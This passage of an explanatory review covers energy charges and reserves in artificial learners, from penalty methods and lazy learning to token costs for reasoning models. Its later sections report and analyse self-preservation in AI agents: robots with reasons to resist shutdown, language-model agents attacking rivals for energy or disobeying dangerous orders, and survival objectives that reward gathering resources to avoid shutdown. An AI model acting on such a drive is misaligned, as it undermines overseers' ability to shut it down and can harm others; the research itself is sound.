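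The result doesn't show that linear networks are better at continual learning in general. Several linear layers can represent only what a single linear layer can, so greater depth probably helped by changing how the network learned. The predictor was also linear, which may have favoured linear networks. The networks had at most four layers, but training calculated gradients through ten steps, or about 40 layers in effect. Lewandowski and colleagues say this can make training unstable and may partly explain the ReLU networks' failure.

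### From joules to bits

These theories limit operations per step, bits of information or the number of memory states, and none limits energy directly. These limits are budgets rather than reserves, because the capacity an agent uses today doesn't affect how much it has tomorrow.

If every operation on an agent's hardware takes at least a certain amount of energy, a limit on energy also limits computation. Suppose a device can use one joule per step, each operation takes 10 picojoules, and predicting and learning together take six operations per weight. The device can do 100 billion operations per step, enough for a network of about 17 billion weights. If the network uses every weight at each step and has no other memory, the limit on weights also limits how much information it can hold. More efficient chips would allow more weights with the same energy budget.

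An energy limit restricts an agent's capacity less if the agent can store information without processing it. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent could keep its entire history and look up only a few entries at each step. If storing old data takes almost no energy, the memory could keep growing on a fixed energy budget. But searching a larger memory usually takes more computation, so an energy limit still restricts how much of the memory is useful.

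Limits on memory and energy can also favour opposite behaviour. The electricity forecaster relearns each pattern because it lacks the memory to store both, but relearning uses energy to change its weights. If energy were scarcer than memory, it might do better with a larger network that stores both patterns, or with the compromise. The fly seems closer to the energy case, because after a day without food it stops forming long-term memories of shocks even though its brain has about as much room for memories as before.

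### Adapting without changing weights

Large language models can adapt to a changing world without changing their weights, by using information in their context, the text they process before answering. If a model learned both seasonal price patterns in pretraining, a sentence saying that it's winter might be enough to make it use the right one. Pretraining can thus let a large network store much more of what it needs in a world that exceeds a small network's capacity.

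This is an argument against constantly changing the weights, but it doesn't conflict with Kumar and colleagues' theory. An agent with fixed weights can still learn by changing its context and stored notes, which are part of the agent state. It still has to decide what to keep, because the context has a limited length and longer contexts take more computation.

In *Learning What to Remember*, Lai, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested agents of this kind on tasks involving databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts). The language model's weights never changed. The agents could store a limited number of past experiences and add some of them to the context for a new task. Lai and colleagues also limited how much text the agents could write and how many steps they could take.

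Under these limits, several existing memory methods did little better than no memory, and in some environments memory methods did much worse. An experience can resemble the current task without being useful for it, and an agent with few steps has little chance to recover from a bad choice. Lai and colleagues' method, TokenWorth, estimates how useful each stored experience will be for the current task and updates these estimates based on whether the agent succeeds. When the memory is full, it removes the experience with the lowest average value for recent tasks. TokenWorth wrote the least text of the methods they tested and had the highest success rate in all three environments, both with a model they ran themselves and with one they accessed through an online service.

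These results show that an agent can improve without changes to its language model, but not that context alone is enough, because TokenWorth also trains the parameters of a small separate program that chooses the memories. TokenWorth never repeats a task without a chosen memory, so it can't measure whether that memory caused a success. Lai and colleagues compared only agents with fixed models, so the results don't show whether retraining the model would have worked better.

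Many companies combine fixed weights with occasional retraining. Kumar and colleagues describe a typical forecasting system that trains a new network each month on the past year's data and uses it unchanged until the next month. They consider this wasteful because each network starts from scratch and makes no use of the computation that trained earlier ones. A model can also adapt through text in its context, which avoids the energy needed to change weights, but it has to process that text again each time it uses it. For a lesson the model will need thousands of times, changing the weights once could take less energy.

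## Charging artificial learners for energy

Rereading a long context and changing a network's weights both take energy, but training will favour the option that takes less only if energy affects the objective. If P is performance and E is the energy used, the objective with a penalty is to maximise

P − λE,

where λ is the price of a unit of energy in units of performance. With a budget B, it is to maximise P while keeping

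E ≤ B.

These objectives often lead to the same choice, but not always.

### Prices and limits

Suppose a developer can use a large network that is right 90% of the time and takes 10 units of energy per task, a small one that is right 80% of the time and takes 2 units, or no network at all. With a penalty, their scores are:

| | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | 0.80 | 0.40 | −4.10 |
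| Small network | 0.78 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| No network | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best choice is the large network when λ is 0.01, the small one when λ is 0.05, and doing nothing when λ is 0.5. The large network uses 8 more units than the small one for an extra 0.1 of accuracy, so it is the better choice only if λ is below 0.0125. The small network is better than doing nothing if λ is below 0.4.

Here, for every budget, some λ leads to the same choice of network. A budget of 10 or more allows the large network, which any λ below 0.0125 also selects. A budget of at least 2 but less than 10 allows only the small network, which any λ between 0.0125 and 0.4 also selects.

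The option a penalty selects performs best among those that use no more energy. If another option performed better without using more energy, it would have a higher P − λE, and the penalty would have selected it instead. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls the method "fail-safe" for this reason, and notes that it works for any set of options, not only for smooth functions. But the method may not find a solution for every budget.

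Suppose there is also a medium network with an accuracy of 0.84 that uses 6 units of energy. It is the best choice for a budget of 6, but it does not score highest at any λ. When λ is 0.0125, the large and small networks both score 0.775 and the medium one scores 0.765. The large network scores highest when λ is lower, and the small network does when λ is higher. The medium network never scores highest because using each of the other two half the time would give an accuracy of 0.85 for the same average energy. If its accuracy were 0.87, it would score highest for any λ between 0.0075 and 0.0175.

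A suitable λ exists for every energy budget if each extra unit of energy improves performance by less than the one before. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that deep learning rarely satisfies such conditions. In their counterexample, we can treat cos x as the error and sin x as the energy, with x between 0 and π/2. If the energy limit is 0.6, the lowest possible error is 0.8. But no λ gives this solution, because the penalised total, cos x + λ sin x, is always lowest at one end of the range. If λ is below 1, the minimum uses one unit of energy and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it uses none and the error is 1.

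Even when a suitable λ exists, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a network in which at least half the weights must be zero. Finding a λ that met this target closely took seven full training runs. Another approach adjusts λ during a single run, raising it when the network exceeds the limit and lowering it when the network is below it. This also solved the cosine problem, provided the adjustments included enough damping.

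Ramirez and colleagues add that developers can relax a penalty without anyone noticing, because lowering λ looks like routine tuning, whereas raising B openly changes the requirement. They accept that penalties suit preferences that aren't strict requirements. Saving energy can be a preference or a strict requirement. A data centre can usually buy more electricity, so a penalty based on its price makes sense, while a limit better describes a phone battery that has to last all day.

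### When the price has to move

If a budget limits only average energy use, an agent can alternate between options. Using the large network for half of its tasks and the small one for the rest gives an average accuracy of 0.85 and uses an average of 6 units of energy per task. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) finds that penalties and limits on averages lead to the same set of best trade-offs in reinforcement learning.

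A fixed penalty may not make the agent choose the right mixture of large and small networks. When λ is 0.0125, the two networks score equally under the penalty, so an agent that always uses the large one scores as well as one that mixes them correctly, but it exceeds the energy budget.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem for an agent that patrols two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much time as possible at a base between them, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. Choosing at random between the moves available at each step meets the requirements exactly.

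Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed reward for each step in a region. If the region reward is below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can and spends too little time in the regions. If it is above 1, the agent can stay in one region forever. At exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, including the ones that break the rules. Giving the regions different rewards doesn't help.

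Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continuing to change the weights on the rewards while the agent operates. With the two networks, λ could start at zero and change after each task by 0.001 × (E − 6). Using the large network raises λ by 0.004, and using the small one lowers it by the same amount. An agent that always picks the option with the higher penalised score uses the large network for the first four tasks, which brings λ to 0.016. It then alternates between the networks, so its average energy use approaches 6 units.

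To do this, the agent needs the current value of λ, so Calvo-Fullana and colleagues include λ among its inputs and train it on many values. They prove, under standard assumptions, that the agent's long-run averages satisfy the limits and that its performance comes close to the best possible, and closer still when the adjustments to λ are smaller.

A limit on the long-run average still permits temporary overspending, as in the first four tasks. An agent can instead keep a running total of its remaining allowance. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) compares two ways to use that total. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent overspends, so the agent should never overspend. The 2026 method sets a finite penalty based on how the latest action changes the total. Like Keramati and Gutkin's reward for reducing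 drive, this penalty is a difference between two successive values, so most of the terms cancel when the penalties are summed over time.

These allowances resemble a reserve because past spending affects later choices, but overspending doesn't stop the agent from operating. Ter Horst and Zambrano tested a system that combines a penalty with an internal reserve. The system scores each possible change to its structure by adding the prediction loss to fixed multiples of the added complexity and the energy used.

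### What the charge is for

*Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that turns a solar panel to follow the sun. Its computer uses some of the electricity the panel generates, so its reward could be the electricity generated minus the electricity used. Since both are in the same units, nobody has to choose a λ.

Such an agent could use energy to run its network, change the network's weights and turn the panel. Charging for running the network encourages a smaller network or fewer decisions. Charging for weight changes encourages fewer or smaller learning steps, and has no effect once the agent stops learning. Charging for movement encourages the agent to turn the panel less, even if planning each turn takes more computation. The small penalty for effort in Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animals is a charge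 for movement.

Penalising a network for using its connections can make it rely more on the important ones. In the brain, a signal that reaches a synapse often fails to release any neurotransmitter. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (Schug, Benzing and Steger, 2021) builds this into an artificial network by making each connection work only some of the time. Training raises the probability that a connection works if the learning rule would change it a lot, and otherwise lowers that probability. Training also penalises large weights.

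Schug and colleagues trained the network to recognise handwritten digits and used the average strength of its connections as a measure of energy. The network provided more information about the digits per unit of energy than an ordinary network. A network whose connections all had the same probability of working did worse than the ordinary one, so unreliable connections save energy only if the network learns which ones need to be reliable. Most connections ended up with a low probability of working, and removing those first did much less damage than removing connections at random.

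### Weights that go back and forth

Li and van Rossum studied the energy used to change weights. They began with a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that sorts patterns into two classes. Whenever it misclassifies a pattern, its learning rule moves each weight up or down by a fixed step. The perceptron goes through the patterns repeatedly until it classifies them all correctly.

Li and van Rossum assume that the energy used is proportional to the size of the change. The total is then the distance that all the weights travel:

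M = Σ_i Σ_t |w_i(t) − w_i(t − 1)|,

where w_i(t) is weight i after step t. A weight that moves up one step, down one and up again travels three steps but finishes only one step from where it started. This happens often, because correcting one pattern can undo part of the correction for another, and both changes use energy.

The minimum energy is the amount needed to move each weight straight to its final value. Those values aren't known in advance, so the minimum is a benchmark that ordinary learning can't be expected to reach.

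To estimate how far learning exceeds this minimum, Li and van Rossum treat each weight's path as a random walk. After K updates of size η, a weight has travelled a distance of Kη, but on average it is only about η√(2K/π) from its starting point. The ratio of these distances is √(πK/2). In simulations with P random patterns and N synapses, K was about 2P/(2 − P/N)². Substituting this gives a ratio of

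√(πP)/(2 − P/N).

For 1,900 patterns on 1,000 synapses, this gives about 770 times the minimum energy, while Li and van Rossum give about 900. Most of the difference is probably because the weights don't follow a perfect random walk. The variance of their final positions is about 20% smaller than the theory assumes, and correcting for this would raise the estimate to about 860.

The ratio is so high because this perceptron can store at most about 2,000 random patterns, and learning gets much slower near that limit. For 1,000 patterns, the formula gives a ratio of only 56.

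### Storing changes cheaply first

Li and van Rossum propose reducing the waste with *synaptic caching*. Each weight has a temporary part and a lasting part, and the neuron uses their sum. Learning changes only the temporary part, which fades and may take some energy to maintain. When the temporary part of any weight passes a threshold, the neuron adds all the temporary parts to the lasting ones and resets them to zero.

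This saves energy because many changes cancel out before the neuron stores them permanently. A random walk takes about 100 updates to get ten steps from its start. If the threshold is ten steps, the neuron makes one lasting change of size 10 instead of 100 changes of size 1, so it uses about a tenth of the energy for lasting changes.

A higher threshold lets more changes cancel out, but the neuron then has to maintain larger temporary changes and loses more of what it has learned as they fade. The best threshold is therefore intermediate. If temporary changes used no energy and never faded, the neuron could wait until the end of training to make lasting changes and use only the minimum energy. If a temporary change took as much energy as a lasting one, caching would save no energy.

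Li and van Rossum also trained a network with 100 hidden units (artificial neurons between the input and the output) on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Without caching, training used at least 20 times the minimum energy. With caching, the total ranged from the minimum to the amount used without caching, depending on how fast temporary changes faded and how much energy they took to maintain. The fly's anaesthesia-resistant memory also fades and uses little energy, which fits the idea of caching, but nobody has measured the energy needed to maintain such temporary changes.

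Van Rossum and Pache compare caching to batching, in which a program adds up the changes from several examples before it updates the weights. Developers already train most large networks this way, so they may be getting much of the energy saving that caching could provide.

### Changing fewer weights

Van Rossum and Pache's competitive plasticity reduces the number of weights that change. They measured energy in two ways, by the total size of the weight updates and by the number of updates. The second measure may suit computers better, because writing a number to memory takes the same energy whatever its value.

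Van Rossum and Pache trained networks with 100 to 10,000 hidden units on MNIST until the networks classified 95% of a separate set of images correctly. Ordinary training updates every weight for every example, so larger networks use more energy even though they need fewer examples. According to the trends they found, a network with ten times as many hidden units needs about 5.6 times as many updates, and the total movement of its weights is about 2.7 times as large.

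One way to prevent this is to restrict learning to a fixed set of about 60 to 100 hidden units and all their incoming and outgoing connections. The energy then no longer depends on the size of the whole network. Choosing the incoming and outgoing connections together matters because a change to a unit's inputs is less useful if its outputs can't change too. Picking a new random set of connections for each example saved no energy.

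Another way is to calculate all the proposed changes for an example but make only the largest ones. In a network with 1,000 hidden units, changing about 1% of the connections from the input each time greatly reduced the number of updates. It had much less effect on the distance travelled, because a few large steps can cover the same distance as many small ones.

These comparisons can't show how much accuracy the methods lose, because every network trained until it reached 95% accuracy. In a separate test, van Rossum and Pache trained a network with 100 hidden units until it stopped improving. Letting only a fixed part of the network learn lowered its final accuracy, while making only the largest changes barely lowered it. They also found similar energy savings on Fashion-MNIST, a set of images of clothing.

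They extrapolate that ordinary training of a network as large as a macaque's primary visual cortex would take 100,000 times more updates than necessary. This estimate is uncertain because their largest network had about 8 million connections, while that part of the macaque's brain has about 300 billion.

### Learning from mistakes

The loss function can also make learning use more energy. When each image has one correct label, cross-entropy loss reaches zero only if the network gives that label a probability of exactly 1, which requires infinitely large weights. Training therefore keeps changing the weights even after the network classifies every image correctly. For this reason, van Rossum and Pache used squared error instead.

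Pache and van Rossum (2023), in *Lazy learning*, go further and skip examples the network already gets right. In the simplest version, which they call pure lazy learning, the weights change only when the network misclassifies the current example. On MNIST, this reduced the distance the weights travelled by a factor of 2.2 to 4.5. But the networks did not reach 97.5% accuracy on new images in 50 passes through the training data, whereas ordinary training reached it within 10.

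Pure lazy learning stops as soon as an answer is right, even if only barely, so a slight difference in a new image can lead to a mistake. It is also more sensitive to faulty data, because fewer examples change the weights as the network improves, and a single mislabelled image can then have a large effect. MNIST, for example, contains an image that looks like a 7 but is labelled 4.

The main version of lazy learning avoids most of these problems by continuing to learn from any example the network has ever misclassified. These examples made up at most 17% of the MNIST training images. Pache and van Rossum found that lazy learning reached the same accuracy as ordinary training with about a tenth as many updates.

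Lazy learning was also tested on the digits from Extended MNIST, which has four times as many training images as MNIST. An ordinary network with 1,000 hidden units reached a best accuracy of 99.165%, and lazy learning reached the same accuracy 7.6 times faster. With lazy learning, smaller networks became more accurate as well as faster to train. Lazy learning did not reduce accuracy in these tests, but recognising digits is an easy task by current standards. It is less clear what should count as a mistake for a language model, because several next words are often reasonable.

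### From updates to joules

The energy savings from caching, competitive plasticity and lazy learning are all estimates from models of energy use. Pache and van Rossum measured computing time but not electricity use, which can't be determined from time alone because a computer's power use can vary while it runs.

A tenfold reduction in updates does not necessarily reduce electricity use tenfold. With lazy learning, the network still has to classify every example to find out which ones it gets wrong. Suppose this takes a third of the computation in an ordinary training step. If the program then skips the rest of the step for nine examples out of ten, it reduces the total computation by 60%, not 90%. Lazy learning also tends to need more passes through the data.

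Competitive plasticity has a similar limitation, because the program calculates every proposed change before discarding most of them. It could still save a lot of electricity on hardware where memory uses most of the energy. Van Rossum and Pache note that storing two numbers in a computer's main memory takes far more energy than multiplying them. But the program would have to skip writing the unchanged weights, and ordinary chips may be inefficient at updating a few scattered ones.

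Both studies also updated the weights after each example, whereas graphics chips work most efficiently on large batches. Pache and van Rossum report that the benefits remained in preliminary tests with batches and other standard techniques. To find out how much electricity these methods save, researchers would have to train networks with and without them to the same accuracy on the same machine, and measure the whole machine's electricity use.

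### Deciding less often

Once a network is trained, most of its energy use comes from running it. Orenstein and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to run its network less often while playing Atari games. They started with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward from each possible action and normally makes 12 decisions per second.

Compute DQN, Orenstein and colleagues' version of DQN, chooses both an action and how long to repeat it, so it can make between 1.5 and 12 decisions per second. Each decision reduces its reward by a fixed amount c. For each game, they set c to the average reward per decision of a fully trained DQN. An agent that played as well as DQN and decided as often would therefore have a total reward of about zero.

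Compute DQN made 3.6 decisions per second on average and scored higher than DQN in 75% of the 46 games. On a scale where a human player scores 100%, it averaged 233%, compared with 189% for DQN. Its largest loss in any game was 30%.

The charge for computation may have improved play by letting Compute DQN see more of each game. Both agents made 40 million decisions in training, but Compute DQN waited longer between decisions. Orenstein and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the games with the largest reductions in decisions weren't generally those with the largest improvements.

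They also trained an ordinary DQN to make 4 decisions per second. It averaged 202% across 44 games. Compute DQN, which learns when to decide, averaged 225%, about a tenth higher, and did better in 61% of the games. A designer could therefore get most of the reduction in computation, and part of the improvement in score, just by choosing a slower rate.

The agents adapted to the games. In Pong, Compute DQN made more decisions just before the ball reached its paddle and fewer after hitting it. In Breakout, it made fewer decisions while the ball was trapped behind the wall of bricks. When Orenstein and colleagues raised the charge, the agents made fewer decisions. Their scores changed little in Pong but fell in Breakout and Asterix.

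Orenstein and colleagues counted decisions instead of measuring electricity because the count doesn't depend on the hardware and each decision takes roughly the same amount of computation. The saving applies to playing the games, since training used the same number of decisions for both agents. Training may even have used more electricity in total, because the simulator had to generate more frames.

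### Charging for long reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes computation, so a developer can penalize length by giving the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracting λ for every token. The developer can also limit the number of tokens instead.

Suppose λ is 0.0001, so 2,000 extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.2. The table gives made-up success rates for three problems.

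| Problem | Success with 1,000 tokens | Success with 3,000 tokens | Gain minus charge for the extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 97% | −0.18 |
| Hard | 60% | 90% | +0.10 |
| Very hard | 2% | 7% | −0.15 |

With this charge, the model should use the extra tokens only for the hard problem. A limit of 1,000 tokens per answer would prevent that, while a limit of 3,000 would not encourage brevity on the easy problem. A limit on the total for all three problems would work more like the charge, because the model would have to use its tokens where they help most. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method* recommends multipliers like λ for cases like this, in which several independent activities share a limited resource.

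Shorter answers should use less electricity if the model and hardware stay the same. But later tokens can take more computation than earlier ones, so a study that reports only accuracy and length doesn't show how much electricity is saved.

A charge can also discourage a model from learning to solve very hard problems. In the example, even the first 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.1 and give only a 2% chance of success, so the model would do better to guess immediately. But if it always guesses, it gets little practice at the reasoning that might eventually solve the problem. This might not show up in average accuracy if most of the test problems are easy.

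Something similar happened early in training in Breakout, where Compute DQN halved its rate of decisions before it had learned to score. It later learned that frequent decisions were worth the charge, but a model that had stopped trying to solve a problem might not recover. Orenstein and colleagues suggest changing the charge gradually during training. A developer could start with a low charge while the model learns to solve problems, and raise it once the model solves enough of them that answering too soon would reduce its reward.

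## Artificial agents with a reserve to protect

A reasoning model that writes too much under a token penalty gets a lower reward, but it can still attempt the next problem. An agent with a reserve stops when its energy runs out, so it may not get another attempt. As with the fly, a unit of energy therefore matters much more when the reserve is nearly empty than when it is full. A fixed penalty per unit can't reflect this difference.

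### One battery, three objectives

How an agent should treat its reserve depends on its objective. For example, the designer of a delivery robot with a 10-unit battery could reward the robot for having as much charge as possible, for keeping its charge near a set point of 6 units, or for delivering parcels, which it can't do with a flat battery.

Suppose the robot has 2 units of charge left and time to visit one charger. The nearby charger always adds 2 units, while the distant one has an equal chance of adding 6 units or nothing.

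| | Nearby charger | Distant charger |
|---|---|---|
| Average charge afterwards | 4 | 5 |
| Average squared distance from the set point | 4 | 10 |
| Chance of having 3 units, enough for a short delivery | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of having 5 units, enough for a long delivery | 0% | 50% |

A robot that maximises charge should choose the distant charger, while one that protects its set point should choose the nearby one. The delivery robot should avoid the gamble before a short delivery and take it before a long one.

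The objectives also differ when energy is plentiful. If the robot has 6 units and sunlight offers 3 more, the charge maximiser should take them and avoid deliveries, which drain the battery. The set-point robot should refuse the extra energy. If it reached 9 units anyway, it would have a reason to run its motors just to get back to 6. The delivery robot should store the energy if it might need it to deliver a parcel.

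Whether a robot has a reason to avoid shutdown depends on how its designer scores the time it is off. If those hours earn zero reward, a robot rewarded every hour for its charge loses reward whenever it is off, while a robot rewarded for delivering one parcel loses reward only if it is shut down before the delivery.

The set-point robot may score higher when it is off. Suppose it loses the square of its deviation every hour and expects to be 2 units from its set point for the next ten hours. Running would score −40 and shutdown would score 0. If the designer adds 5 points for every hour of operation, running scores 10 and shutdown still scores 0, so staying on becomes the better choice. If the robot always ran for exactly ten hours, the bonus would not change its best action.

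*Energentic Intelligence* (Karagöz, 2025) proposes survival as an agent's whole objective. The agent should maximise its survival horizon, the last moment at which the energy it has harvested still covers what it has used. In a simple simulation, a policy that computed at a constant rate failed by the fifth step because it ran short of energy and overheated. A policy that only harvested energy survived but did no computing. A third policy learned to harvest enough energy to compute occasionally without overheating.

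Karagöz presents the third policy as behaviour that emerges from the need to survive. But the policy that only harvested also survived, so survival alone gives the agent no reason to compute. Something else must explain the computing, perhaps the custom reward Karagöz used in training. The formula for the survival horizon also leaves out the starting charge. Under this formula, a robot that starts with a full battery but always uses slightly more than it harvests has no survival horizon, though it might run for days.

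Designers can also combine objectives. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes supplementing the agent's ordinary task with a penalty for deviations in internal variables, such as stored energy, heat and mechanical strain. It also suggests that an agent in poor condition should explore less and rely more on actions that have worked before. This would usually protect a robot with a low battery, but if every charger it knows has stopped working, the robot would need to explore to find another.

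### Survival as a way to train

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the idea of survival to train agents that can't die. At each step, the designer measures by how much the agent exceeds certain limits, such as the maximum torque on a joint. An excess of c gives the agent a continuation probability of

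α = e^(−sc),

where the constant s determines how strict the limits are. The method multiplies both the reward for that step and the discount factor by α. The simulated flies discount the future in the same way, with 1 − h in place of α, where h is the daily hazard. The difference is that the designer chooses this hazard.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the total discounted reward is 100 for an agent that stays within its limits and about 8 for one whose violations keep α at 0.9.

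A constant reward can change what the agent should do, as it can for the set-point robot. Suppose the designer wants to reduce effort, and each step takes 0.3 units.

| Reward per step | Total within the limits | Total when α is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −30 | −2.5 |
| 1 − 0.3 | 70 | 5.8 |

When the reward is only a penalty for effort, the agent scores higher by breaking the limits, because an early "death" saves it from further effort. Adding 1 to the reward at each step reverses this. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the constant adds the agent's probability of survival to the objective. Their theory requires rewards that are never negative, which rules out the case in the first row.

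Researchers trained three simulated human bodies to walk with little effort, subject to limits on walking speed, the force of each footfall, joint torque and muscle use. The most complex body had 90 muscles. With the new method, its gait was at best close to human measurements for 62.9% of each stride, compared with 64.6% for an existing method. The new method reached its best result after 21 million training steps and the existing one after 90 million. Each method had only three runs, and the researchers picked the best point in training for each, so the comparison of training speed is rough.

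The simulation continued when an agent exceeded a limit, and only the reward calculation treated this as a possible death. The agents therefore learned from a survival objective without having a reserve. Milosevic and colleagues recommend a cumulative budget for quantities such as fuel, because their method doesn't track how much of anything is left. A survival probability can also understate a disaster. If a robot greatly exceeds a limit in one run out of a hundred, its survival probability falls by at most one percentage point, however much damage it does.

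### Evolving agents that can and can't run out

Selection can favour agents that protect a reserve without giving any of them an objective. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) simulates agents that have no rewards and don't learn during their lives. They need food and water to survive, and their offspring inherit slightly altered neural networks. Agents that gather more resources have more offspring, so their traits spread.

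*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes worlds where food and water were far apart. Agents with a sense of direction evolved to make long trips between the ocean and the land. This behaviour was more stable in large worlds than in small ones, where it sometimes appeared and then vanished by chance. The largest populations had more than 60,000 agents. Some populations also evolved fighting, in which the winner takes the resources on a square. Aggression spread without anyone rewarding it and without any agent needing a goal of survival.

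*Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke) studies whether the energy a network uses affects how large it evolves to be. The agents spend 100 steps on a grid with ten edible and ten poisonous items, which differ in colour. An edible item adds 1 to an agent's score and a poisonous one subtracts 1. Each generation has 150 agents, which practise for 1,000 episodes before the researchers score them. The best 15 become parents. Their offspring inherit the parents' network structure and starting weights, but not what the parents learned.

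In one version, every agent loses 0.01 per step, and in the other, the loss is proportional to the size of the agent's network. The researchers ran both versions for 400 generations, with between one and four seasons in each episode, and repeated every combination 20 times.

When larger networks used more energy, agents evolved smaller networks in all four environments, with no statistically significant loss of food. The number of seasons affected network size only when size used energy, in which case networks that evolved with four seasons were smaller than those that evolved with one or two. Biologists have proposed both that changing conditions favour larger brains, which help animals adapt, and that available energy limits brain size. Heesom-Green and colleagues conclude that their results support the energy explanation, because agents also found less food when there were more seasons.

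However, their agents couldn't run out of energy. The researchers left out an energy budget because, in an earlier study, agents that exhausted their energy had shorter lives and so less time to score than the others. Doubling the size of the initial network therefore lowers the score by one unit per episode, the value of one edible item, however much the agent eats. Even an agent that eats little can sustain a large network. It seems more likely that, in the harder environments, extra connections didn't help agents find enough additional food to offset the penalty.

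The seasons may also be less demanding than the word suggests. Each has its own edible colour and its own poisonous one, and apparently no colour is edible in one season and poisonous in another. An agent with four seasons has more colours to learn, but never has to revise what it knows about any of them.

### Language models that pay for their tokens

In *The Energy Society* (2026), Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli gave language-model agents a reserve of energy that their own reasoning uses up. Each simulation has five agents and lasts up to 30 rounds. In each round the agents can discuss what to do, and each then attempts a job, donates energy or does nothing. The jobs are multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty. An agent with no energy left stops until another agent donates some.

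A call to a model uses

0.015 × T × √S

units of energy, where T is the number of tokens it writes and S is its size in billions of parameters. Writing 1,000 tokens uses 30 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion.

The prompt gives all agents survival as their main motivation. The competitive version adds the goal of maximising their own energy, and the cooperative version adds the goal of maximising the group's total. The table shows averages over five runs.

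| | Smallest models (three agents) | 8 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active rounds, competitive | 30 | 14.0 | 5.2 |
| Active rounds, cooperative | 23.8 to 30 | 19.2 | 10.4 |
| Energy earned per unit used, competitive | 1.13 to 1.42 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Energy earned per unit used, cooperative | 0.71 to 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

The largest model used about 3.6 times as much energy per round as the first of the small models. The size charge explains a factor of only 1.5, so most of the difference arose because it wrote more text.

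When Hansen and colleagues removed the size charge, no agent ran out of energy. But this also cut the total energy charge per token to half for the smallest models and a third for the largest, so the result doesn't show whether equal charges alone would have kept the larger models from running out. Hard jobs made up 38% of the competitive agents' attempts in both versions, so the extra energy didn't make them more willing to take risks.

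No agent donated in the competitive version. In the cooperative version, 29% of the first small model's actions were donations, mostly to the two larger models, and it ran out of energy in two of the five runs. These donations were a poor way to maximise the group's energy, because the largest model earned only about 36 units for every 100 it used. The agents may have been following the usual meaning of cooperation rather than calculating what would raise the total.

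In a separate version, agents could also harm each other by spending 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one agent did this, four times in total. Sabotage also meant giving up a turn at a job, so the agents may have refrained because of what they would lose more than out of goodwill.

### What comes from the prompt

The donation experiment didn't train its agents, and their only information about their energy came from the prompt. The competitive and cooperative versions differed mainly in the wording of the goal, so the donations show how language models respond to instructions, not what they would learn from having a reserve.

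Language models can also act to survive when the prompt doesn't tell them to. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents in a grid world where moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. The prompt described the world and the possible actions without giving a goal. In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and both Gemini models did in half. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

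GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% when the prompt described the situation as a game. The percentages are consistent with six trials per condition, with five attacks without the game description and one with it. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the wording had an effect.

Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from behind a lethal poison zone. Three models that had always obeyed when the path was safe now obeyed in only a third of trials, but three others still obeyed every time. The researchers suggest that models pick up survival-oriented habits from their training text. This seems plausible, since much of what people write is about avoiding death. But it isn't clear that the models have a general survival instinct, because Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison yet gave away energy it needed to live.

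*The Odyssey of the Fittest* (2025) put agents under more direct pressure. It gave a drive for self-preservation to GPT-4o and two Bayesian agents, one of them shaped by simulated evolution, and had all three play a text adventure. Their choices became less ethical as the danger increased, and the paper concludes that prioritising survival makes unethical behaviour more likely. However, this result compares more and less dangerous situations, so measuring the effect of the drive would also require testing agents without it in the same danger.

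The rule that decides which agents survive also matters. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), six agents contribute resources to shared projects, and every ten turns the simulation removes the one that has contributed least, so reducing a rival's contribution helps an agent as much as raising its own. This incentive comes from ranking the agents, not from giving them a reserve. A robot whose battery runs down at a fixed rate gains nothing from another robot's flat battery unless they compete for the same charger.

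Researchers could test what a survival objective does to a language model by training two copies, one with a reward for surviving and one without, and giving both the same neutral prompt. Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Survival is the Only Reward*. They retrain a model only on actions that gained it a resource linked to its own persistence, but their prompt also states the goal.

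### Why a survival objective could be dangerous

Survival objectives raise a safety concern because they give an agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Suppose an agent earns one point for every day it operates and has a 1% chance each day of being shut down. It can expect to run for another 99 days, or 199 if it halves that chance. If it maximises its points, it also has a reason to gather energy, money or anything else that makes shutdown less likely.

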